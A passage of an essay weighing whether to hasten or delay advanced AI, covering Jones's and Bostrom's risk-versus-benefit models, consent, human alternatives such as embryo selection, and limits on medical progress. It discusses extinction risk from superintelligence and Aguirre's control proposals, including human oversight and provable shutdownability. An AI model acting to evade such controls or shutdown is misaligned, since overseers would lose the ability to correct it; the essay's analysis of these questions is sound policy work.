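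He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and growth of 10% outweighs that. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the 1% risk cancels out the benefit of the growth, and the society should switch the AI off.

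How soon this happens depends on how quickly money loses its value:

- Suppose first that every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility. The society should run the AI for 40 years. If people survive, they are 55 times as rich, but there is a one-in-three chance that they don't.
- Suppose instead that extra money loses its value faster, with what economists call a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. The society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

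If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should never switch the AI on in either case, because the danger costs 12% of consumption and the growth is still worth only 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures as an illustration. They show how much the decision can depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure.

With the higher risk aversion, even unlimited wealth adds little to wellbeing in Jones's model. If the average American's wellbeing is 6 today, no income, however large, can raise it above 7. Risking extinction for unlimited wealth would make sense only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven.

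Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. Jones says they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so one can weigh years of life gained against years lost. He finds that if AI greatly reduces mortality, even people who would take hardly any risk for money may accept a large existential risk. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, doubling average remaining life from 40 years to 80 would justify a risk of up to 50%.

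So longer lives do more for the case for speed than the other things AI might improve. For people with the higher risk aversion, cheaper goods and faster growth justify only a small chance of extinction, and a large chance is worth considering only if AI would add many years to their lives. Jones's result also casts doubt on Bostrom's assumption that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. If infinite wealth can raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, most of the improvement would have to come from better health or something else that money can't buy.

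### Whose gamble it is

Even people who agree about the risks have more or less reason to hurry depending on their age. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying each year and a 50-year-old has a 0.5% chance. If the AI risk starts at 50% and *k* is 10%, the simplified rule gives a best wait of about three years for the older person and about 23 for the younger. The younger person's wait is rather shorter if we allow for ageing.

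Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people. He argues that if public policy gives extra weight to the worse off, the best launch date is earlier. He rejects the opposing view that someone who has reached 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

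Whoever picks the launch date therefore favours some people over others, and also decides for those who don't want to gamble at all. This troubles Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom, he wants informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks it's reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all.

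Bostrom doesn't seem to have answered him directly, but he has replied to similar objections on LessWrong. He wrote that a heart patient presumably makes the final decision about an operation, but somebody can still analyse it to help them decide. Similarly, one can work out which launch date would serve people's interests without settling who should choose it. This is a fair defence of the paper as advice. But the comparison with surgery makes consent look more important, because a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be doing something badly wrong even if the operation raised the patient's life expectancy.

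Häggström also argues that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He suspects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, but his guess is believable, and as he says, overruling such people for the sake of their life expectancy would be a kind of paternalism.

A LessWrong reader made a similar point, listing wishes that the calculation leaves out, such as for one's children to be happy, for the world not to end and to live in a world one understands. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thought AI could help people understand the world by providing better explanations. He also thought that concern for children is a reason for delay, while concern for ageing parents is a reason for speed.

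That answer covers only children who are already alive. Häggström says he cares about future generations too, and even a little concern for them changes the result greatly. One reader of the LessWrong post reran the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who might live later. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. They could still expect another 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Bostrom's case for hurrying therefore holds only if people care almost exclusively about those already alive.

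Bostrom told his LessWrong readers that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström finds such disclaimers infuriating, because they let Bostrom publish a case for haste and then, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. The complaint is only partly fair, since Bostrom says near the start that his analysis is limited to that view and repeats this in his conclusion. But he also sums up his findings in a slogan about what to do, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which people can easily quote without mentioning that the analysis leaves out future people.

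Polls in the United States have generally found that many more people want AI development to slow down than to speed up, which gives no support to the idea that most people have consented to going faster. But Americans are a small part of the world's population, and questions about pace don't measure how many people would accept some danger in return for a much longer life.

A majority that chose to wait would also be deciding for others, including terminally ill people who would gladly have taken the risk. Those people have a real complaint, since some of them will die during the delay. But a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while building AI quickly would also risk the lives of everyone who voted to wait.

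## The objection that people could do the same work

Bostrom's heart patient can either have the operation or live with the disease. Many critics of building AI quickly think humanity has another option, because researchers were curing diseases long before computers existed and can keep doing so. The strength of this objection depends on what the critics think people can do.

### Three strengths of the same objection

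The boldest claim is that people could achieve everything AI could, and about as soon. If that were true, AI could not supply more or better intelligence than people can, and there would be little reason to build AGI at any speed. The claim is hard to defend now. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Mathematicians had worked on such problems for years without solving them.

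Perhaps they would have succeeded eventually. Some critics claim only that people could achieve most of what matters without AI, but later. These critics reject the part of the third premise that says the gains would never come without AI, but they concede the part that says the gains would come much later. Their claim gives no reason to wait unless AI is dangerous, because someone who accepted it and thought AGI perfectly safe would still want the gains sooner.

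Other critics claim that people could achieve enough without AI that there is no hurry to build it. They deny the fourth premise, that waiting does more harm than good, because they think it does little harm. Waiting does little harm only if people make progress during the wait. In the invented example of the cancer cure, a five-year delay causes 2.5 million deaths even if people find the cure themselves in 2050. It would cause far fewer if they had very good treatments by 2033.

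### Whether the choice is now or never

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible before he decided that making it safe was a separate problem. They think humanity can either rush, which they expect would kill everyone, or take the time to do the job properly.

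They concede that superintelligence could cure diseases far sooner than people could. But they think the sick would have a better chance of survival without it, for three reasons. Biomedical research will continue, and approaches such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines are still at an early stage. Specialised AI can speed that research up. And people who die before the cures arrive could have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them.

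Whether the sick have better odds this way depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose a patient has five years to live, and a superintelligence launched today would cure them if it didn't kill everybody. If the risk of extinction is 95%, the launch gives the patient a 5% chance, so human medicine and brain preservation need to give them only slightly more than 5%. If the risk is 20%, they need to give more than 80%, which nobody can promise from five years of research on a disease like pancreatic cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone, so the argument works for them. It is much weaker for somebody who shares their hopes for medicine but thinks AI is less dangerous than they do.

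Brain preservation, the least familiar of the three proposals, uses chemicals or extreme cold to keep the brain's structure intact after the heart stops. Nobody has revived a preserved person, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that could offer immortality could almost surely also restore someone from a well-preserved brain. If so, a preserved patient doesn't need superintelligence to be built quickly and can wait for a safe one.

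Preservation would change Bostrom's calculation a good deal if many people chose it. If everyone who died during a delay had an even chance of revival after a successful launch, the effect on the simplified rule would be the same as halving the death rate, and the best wait in the standard example would grow from nine years to about 15. But organisations have preserved only a few hundred people, while 62 million die each year. If one dying person in a hundred chose preservation, and half of those eventually came back, the harm of waiting would fall by 0.5%. So preservation may be worth trying for a particular patient, but it hardly reduces the total harm of delay unless it becomes both common and reliable.

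### Tools under human direction

Yudkowsky and Soares mention specialised AI in a couple of sentences. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, has worked out what relying on specialised AI might involve. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and encourage what he calls Tool AI, systems that people control and that don't replace them.

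He sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo is extremely capable but only plays the board game Go. He considers systems like these the least problematic. Systems that combine two of the three properties are more useful and more dangerous, so they would need careful management. He would forbid only systems that combine all three.

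Aguirre thinks control has two parts. People have to stay closely involved in what a system is doing and make the key decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, its makers have to guarantee limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers already provide in other fields where accidents kill people. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always shut a system down. He calls this a very ambitious programme, since in early 2025 such proofs were feasible only for short programs and simple properties.

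In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that a world with these tools and no AGI "may lose surprisingly little". Physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, he writes, because "we have those!" Medicine doesn't need a server farm of a million digital geniuses either, since there are already millions of people whose genius AI could help bring out. His proposal is a direct alternative to Amodei's country of geniuses, with the same ambitions but with people doing the work.

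Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost", but he thinks it is worth accepting. He argues that if AGI offers some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can wait until it is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas a rushed launch could kill everyone.

If the wait is short, it is true that "almost everyone" will get the rewards. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die over ten years, or 8% of those now alive. Over 30 years, nearly 1.9 billion would die, almost a quarter. But Aguirre sets no limit on the wait, because he wants it to last until somebody can guarantee safety. If that takes a lifetime, hardly anyone now alive will get the rewards, and "almost everyone" will be true only if it includes people who haven't been born yet.

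Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares also concede part of the case for AI by relying on specialised AI. If it speeds up the search for cures, then machine intelligence is useful to medicine, and research without any AI would be slower. Aguirre concedes more than most critics, because he would allow general systems that only answer questions, and even general systems at human level, so long as they aren't highly autonomous. A system like that might get a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of AGI, which measures what a system can do and not how independently it acts. Aguirre mostly opposes independence and superhuman ability.

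But critics can concede this and still reject haste. The more that tools can do, the less a superintelligence would add, and the less people lose by waiting for it. Barnett's doubt about AlphaFold bears on this argument, because he thinks the systems that would do most for health are those that can replace workers across many jobs. Aguirre would block those systems if they were also autonomous and highly capable.

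It is also unclear whether people could manage the tools safely. Aguirre's own answer is "a clear...maybe". A tool that helps chemists design drugs could also help somebody design a chemical weapon, so he wants strict limits on which systems companies may release to the public. He is hopeful only as long as the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing. The leading systems have since become much more capable and now work on their own for long stretches, so anyone following his plan today would have to withdraw some of them or find new reasons to trust them. In a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *why we should build ai tools not ai replacements with anthony aguirre*, he argues for legal liability, limits on access and external guardrails.

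### Talent that goes unused

Aguirre's plan makes existing researchers more productive, but a society could also have more researchers. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three other economists looked for people who could have become inventors but didn't. They linked patent records to federal tax returns for 1.2 million American inventors. They could trace parents' incomes and where the inventors grew up only for a much smaller group, born in the early 1980s. For children who had attended New York City's public schools, they also had maths test scores.

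Children whose parents were in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early ability, to the extent that maths scores at about age eight measure it, explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Exposure to inventors also seemed to matter. Children who grew up in areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and tended to invent in the same fields as the adults nearby. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up around women who did so, but not if they grew up around men who did.

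Bell and his colleagues call the talented children who never get this chance "lost Einsteins". They calculate that if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families, the United States would have four times as many inventors.

That would be an enormous gain from people who already exist, but it is an upper limit, and no known policy would close every gap. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress, since many protect trivial improvements and some great discoveries are never patented. But the study covers only the United States, and a gifted child in a poor country probably has an even smaller chance of becoming a scientist.

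Quadrupling the number of top biomedical researchers would give perhaps a few hundred thousand, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of AI researchers that Piper imagines. Human researchers have the advantage of thinking more differently from one another, because copies of one AI system are likely to share its blind spots. But human brains can't be copied, so no programme for finding talent can add researchers as fast as a growing data centre can.

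New talent also arrives late. Suppose a campaign to find lost Einsteins begins with schoolchildren in 2026, and the number of researchers suddenly quadruples in 2046. Suppose too, generously, that four times as many researchers make progress four times as fast. If people alone would otherwise have cured pancreatic cancer in 2050, they would cure it in 2047 instead. If the cure would otherwise have taken until 2200, it would come in about 2084, more than a century sooner.

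Looking for talent could greatly weaken the argument that humanity will never get the cures without AI, or will wait centuries for them. But it wouldn't reduce the harm of a five-year delay to an AI that would have found the cure in 2032, because the new researchers are still at school. Funding trained scientists who can't find research posts would help sooner.

### Choosing more intelligent children

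A society could also try to make people more intelligent, which is called intelligence amplification. In principle, this includes drugs and brain implants. These would have the advantage of working on scientists who are already trained, but nobody has yet found one that makes a healthy adult much more intelligent. Parents can already buy a form of amplification for their children, though.

In fertility treatment, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and choose an embryo to transfer to the womb. For embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A statistical model adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a score, and the parents can pick the highest-scoring embryo. The method works without changing any DNA because siblings differ genetically, each inheriting a different random half of each parent's genes.

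In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the whole population. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results, they simulated ten million couples and found that picking the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points on average, compared with picking one at random.

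Those numbers depended on a much better genetic test than existed at the time. The blog post predicted a good one within five to ten years. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the American company Nucleus Genomics presented in September 2026. The model examines about seven million genetic variants and explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability among siblings.

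Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who don't use the test would get an average embryo, not the lowest one, so the number to compare with Shulman and Bostrom's is the gain over an average embryo, about 7.2 points. This implies that the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of about 4.65 points. The table uses the two standard deviations to calculate the gain for other numbers of embryos.

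| Embryos to choose from | Average gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Average gain with Nucleus's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 IQ points | 2.6 IQ points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.1 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much, because each additional one is less likely to beat the best so far. Going from ten to 100 adds less than the first ten did, and a couple in ordinary fertility treatment will never have 100.

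All these gains are predictions, since nobody has followed selected children to adulthood. Other estimates for the best of ten embryos are similar. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at nine points, given the kind of genetic data available in 2016 and 2017. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, puts the gain at six points and notes that one person's scores on two tests a month apart differ by eight points on average. A couple therefore has good reason not to expect a visibly cleverer child. This is a weaker objection to selection across a population, because random differences between tests cancel out over many people, leaving the average gain.

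Even a small average gain could matter for science, which may depend heavily on exceptional people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 7.2 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 170 would, more than four times as many. But few parents use fertility treatment. If 3% of children were born after this kind of selection, their generation would have about 10% more people above 145.

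Children born through embryo selection would also have to grow up before they could do research. A child selected now will be born in 2027 and could start in about 2047, or later in fields with long training. If research careers last 40 years, a quarter of working researchers in 2057 would come from the first ten years of selected births. The number of researchers with an IQ above 145 would then be only about 2.5% higher than without selection. Shulman and Bostrom similarly wrote in 2014 that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

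Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects if scientists could repeat the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm within six months, combine these to make new embryos, and start again. Five rounds would take about two and a half years. The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which might put many people off. The children would still need 20 years to become scientists, so even if the technique worked tomorrow, the first of them would start work around 2050.

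Selection is also controversial, which is likely to slow it further. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that clinics don't yet have enough evidence to offer this sort of screening, and that choosing children for intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, after concluding that the company hadn't shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. In the surveys cited in the forum entry, from 2004 to 2015, only 13% to 28% of people approved of selecting embryos for intelligence.

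Some objections concern fairness. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Part of what they are buying, like part of the success in Andreessen's statistics, is probably a higher position relative to other people, which doesn't benefit society as a whole.

Intelligence amplification isn't clearly safer than AI in every respect either. Cleverer people could build AI sooner or make better weapons. But they would arrive a few at a time and grow up among other people, so society would have decades to notice if something was going wrong. Critics of haste can reasonably count this slowness as an advantage, but then they can't also claim that amplification will cure people who are ill today.

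### Whether people should do the work

A different objection is that people should do some kinds of work themselves even if AI does them better. Twenty-five Fields medallists made a version of this objection in September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed their declaration.

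The medallists argue that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of mathematics, which is understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required a new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed the solution, simplified it and eventually put it in a textbook that a student could follow. Supervisors also set students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that if AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, people will get the answers without the understanding, and mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another. Michael Harris (2026) had already written in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

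This challenges a new part of the case for speed, the assumption that a solved problem brings the same benefit whoever solves it. The medallists think much of the benefit comes from the work people do to solve it. In their view, a year's delay before AI proves a theorem may do no harm and may even help.

Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, disagrees. He explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps. He didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. He accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and got nowhere, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive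 powers that helped him when he met it in class years later.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works at Google DeepMind, writes that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, so they can build on machine proofs too. He compares the famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, a task that once took great ingenuity and that satellites now do for everyone. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he says universities and journals have rewarded people for results for decades, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

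Doğan is right that the incentives are older than AI, but the medallists could still be right about what AI will do to them. Nguyen's comparison works better for some problems than for others. A sailor wants to know where the ship is and has no reason to enjoy the calculation. Someone who works on a theorem for ten years usually wants to see why it is true, and an unreadable proof won't satisfy them. An AI that explained its proofs well would answer much of this complaint, but students would still miss the practice they get from struggling with a problem.

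Medicine is closer to navigation, in that a patient with pancreatic cancer wants a drug that works and has little reason to care whether a person or a machine designed it. It would be hard to justify asking that patient to wait so that a human biologist can have the satisfaction of making the discovery. The medallists don't ask for that, and they accept that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study. Their point about the value of doing the work carries most weight in mathematics, the arts and other activities that people pursue partly for their own sake, and very little where lives depend on the result.

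Their worry about training does apply to medicine, however. They think AI threatens intellectual work in general, because years of practice have traditionally produced people who can ask new questions as well as answer old ones. If hospitals and drug companies let AI do the work on which young scientists used to learn, there will be fewer experienced human researchers in 20 years. If someone then wanted to switch off a dangerous system, people could no longer do the same work, and more patients would die during the wait for a safer system than would die today.

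## Is a lack of intelligence what holds progress back?

Finding lost Einsteins, selecting embryos and building AGI are all ways of adding intelligence. If medical progress is limited mainly by something else, such as the wait for trial results or a lack of laboratory space, none of them will bring cures quickly. AI would then find a cure only a little sooner than people would, so delaying it would do less harm. But this would also weaken the case for using more human scientists instead of AI, as some critics hope to do.

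### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Amodei forecasts a century of biology in a decade, yet he also gives one of the clearest accounts of what intelligence can't do. Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output that one more unit of something brings. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. He thinks people should ask the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He names five things that can hold up even a very intelligent system:

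- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human ones often take years.
- The right data may not exist. Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that separate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.
- Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. If a forecaster's errors double every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately buys only ten more days of useful forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.
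- People have laws, habits and rights. An AI that respected them would not skip a legally required trial, even if it was sure of the result.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

The last of these seems the least pressing. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader calculated that a common AI chip uses about ten million times the minimum energy physics requires to erase the same amount of information.

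Amodei thinks other limits will hold intelligence back at first, but that greater intelligence will gradually loosen most of them. A clever enough biologist, for example, might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or design a trial that needs fewer patients. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will speed up the rest of science less than people imagine, because the same limits will still apply.

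Some of the LessWrong readers find him too cautious. One argues that AI could apply many times more intellectual labour to a bottleneck than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic, so nobody should be confident that AI couldn't find a way around it. Another suggests that human-like robots could make experiments at least ten times as fast. That is plausible for work that consists mostly of handling samples, but a robot can't make a tumour in a mouse grow faster. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, puts more weight than he does on human imperfections and on institutional and legal constraints.

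### A speed limit for one project

A simple formula shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's time and that AI makes thinking instantaneous. The remaining steps still take 1 − *s* of the original time, so the project can go at most

1/(1 − *s*)

times as fast. If AI makes thinking *k* times as fast instead of instantaneous, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

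| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The same limit applies to AI research. Amodei writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. If coding used to take half of a project's time, automating all of it would at most double the project's speed, unless AI also took over choosing the questions and interpreting the results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report a test in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended tasks. The agents may well improve, but for now people have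 to do some of the thinking.

Suppose that finding a molecule for a new drug and testing it in the laboratory takes five years, and that human trials and approval take another eight. These are illustrative numbers, but drug development does commonly take more than a decade. If AI cut the first five years to nothing, *s* would be 5/13, or 38%, and the drug would arrive in eight years instead of 13, or 1.6 times as fast. But laboratory work also includes growing cells and dosing animals. If those tasks take two of the five years and thinking takes the other three, even instant thought would only shorten the total to ten years.

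To make the whole process ten times as fast, AI would have to cut it to about 16 months, including trials. If trials and approval still took eight years, a drug would have to enter trials by 2028 to reach patients by 2036, the latest date in Amodei's forecast. So his forecast depends on much shorter trials as well as brilliant biologists.

However, the formula limits only how soon each drug arrives, so many could arrive together. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all at once, the first would still take eight years to reach patients, but ten times as many would then follow each year. A patient with two years to live would gain nothing from a drug that entered trials today, while one with 15 years to live might gain a lot. But testing them all would require ten times as many volunteers, doctors and trial sites, or a way to test more drugs with the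 same number.

### Fewer failures and smaller trials

Better drug candidates are one way to get more approved drugs from the same number of trials, because most drugs that enter human trials fail. The first phase of trials mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third usually compares it with existing treatment in many more patients. Suppose that half of all candidates pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and two-thirds of those pass the third. If regulators approve nine-tenths of the remaining drugs, one candidate in ten reaches the market, roughly the industry's usual rate.

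Suppose also that phase one takes two years and 50 patients, phase two takes two years and 200 patients, phase three takes three years and 2,000 patients, and approval takes one more year. All these figures are illustrative.

| Quality of the candidates | Approved out of 100 | Years of testing and review per approved drug | Patients per approved drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed above | 10 | 36 | 4,800 |
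| Twice as many pass the second phase | 20 | 21 | 4,100 |
| Every candidate succeeds | 100 | 8 | 2,250 |

Each approved drug takes eight years of testing and review, plus 28 years of work on drugs that fail, for a total of 36. An AI that proposed only drugs that worked would remove those 28 years without shortening any trial. This is the best reply to the speed-limit formula, in which better thinking doesn't change the other steps.

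The number of patients falls much less, because the third phase needs the most people and most failed drugs never reach it. If trials are short of volunteers, even perfect drug candidates would only about double the number of drugs companies could bring to market.

Drugs that worked better would help more than drugs that merely failed less often. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge study to show that a cancer drug adds a few months of life. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. A third phase that needed 2,000 patients would then need 500. If every candidate also succeeded, each approved drug would need 750 patients instead of 4,800, although regulators might want more to check for rare side effects.

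Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks it should arguably have taken about two. He expects a highly effective drug to take about a year from start to finish. But the vaccines had unusual advantages. So many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results within months, and governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

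How far this example carries over depends on the disease. Previously treated patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer die so soon on standard chemotherapy that a cure would be obvious within a year or two. Showing that a pill prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds might take well over a decade. Treatments for ageing are even harder to test, and Amodei notes that scientists could double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it. He hopes that better experiments on cells and animals will give faster answers. Otherwise, the slowest treatments to test will be those that would let people live for centuries, on which Bostrom's case for speed most depends. People could take them before they were proven to work, but they would risk unknown side effects.

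### Whether cancer research is short of ideas

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more reason than most people to want a quick cure. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and at 35 she has already had her ovaries removed. Amodei was once her mentor. Yet in a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that she hopes for delays.

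This is partly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. She points out that AI does best where it can generate endless data, experiment freely and see exactly what happens, as it can in chess and to a large extent in mathematics and coding. Cancer data are finite and come from slow experiments and trials, and researchers aren't allowed to experiment freely on patients. She adds that researchers haven't yet taken full advantage of existing AI. AlphaFold, for instance, hasn't revolutionised drug development.

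Her point about data is good, but the AlphaFold example is weaker than it looks. DeepMind released the system's predictions in 2021. A drug project that started from those predictions that year and took 13 years would finish in 2034, so we can't conclude much from the lack of a revolution by 2026.

Pierson is certain that AI will help cure cancer, and she would cheer for more powerful systems if that were all they did. She wants delay because of their other effects, and she expects to lose less by waiting because she doubts a cure will come quickly. She also describes how those other effects can hinder a cure. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared that someone might use it to make biological weapons. That made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A few days later the US government barred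 foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. If danger keeps biologists from using the best models, work on safety may bring cures sooner.

In the Center for Humane Technology podcast interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, says that medicine has already had an explosion of intelligence and that it didn't produce many more cures. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, while the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed roughly flat.

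The 73-day figure can't describe useful knowledge, because knowledge that doubled five times a year would grow 32-fold in one year and about a thousandfold in two. If the estimate measures anything, it is probably the volume of papers and data, and nobody can read that much. Amodei could therefore use the same trend to argue the opposite. He thinks hundreds of major discoveries are waiting for someone better at connecting what biologists already know, and unread papers are a natural place to look for them.

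Javorsky's other evidence is harder to answer. She told the Center for Humane Technology that there are already more scientists than there are laboratory benches and equipment for them. If she is right, training four times as many biologists would achieve little unless somebody also paid for more laboratories. An AI biologist would have the same problem. It could still help by choosing experiments better, because a laboratory where two experiments in ten teach something important makes twice the progress of one where only one does. That gain is worthwhile, but adding a million more AI biologists to the same benches wouldn't multiply it a millionfold.

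Javorsky also argues that biology, unlike physics, has no first principles from which an AI could work everything out, and that covering the Earth in computer chips wouldn't be enough to simulate one minute of a person's biology. But drug designers don't need to simulate a whole person. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and doesn't simulate each atom's movements. Javorsky praises specialised AI that learns from libraries of compounds to predict which new drugs will be toxic. If those predictions hold up, fewer drugs should fail for safety reasons, and that wouldn't require AGI.

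*AI vs Cancer summary*, a short version of an essay by Javorsky, concludes that data, regulation and incentives, rather than intelligence, limit progress on such problems. It lists earlier disappointments, including IBM's Watson and 13 years of start-ups that promised to discover drugs with AI. Those failures are a reason to distrust marketing, but they are weaker evidence about systems far more capable than Watson. Amodei concedes part of the complaint in a post quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, where he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

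A lack of money may also hold progress back. Javorsky compares the $540 billion or more that companies will spend on AI and its infrastructure in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion. One per cent of the AI spending would raise the institute's budget by three-quarters. Investors who expect a profit from data centres have no particular reason to give that money to a public institute, but governments could raise the budget even if companies keep building AI.

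### Problems that come from disagreement

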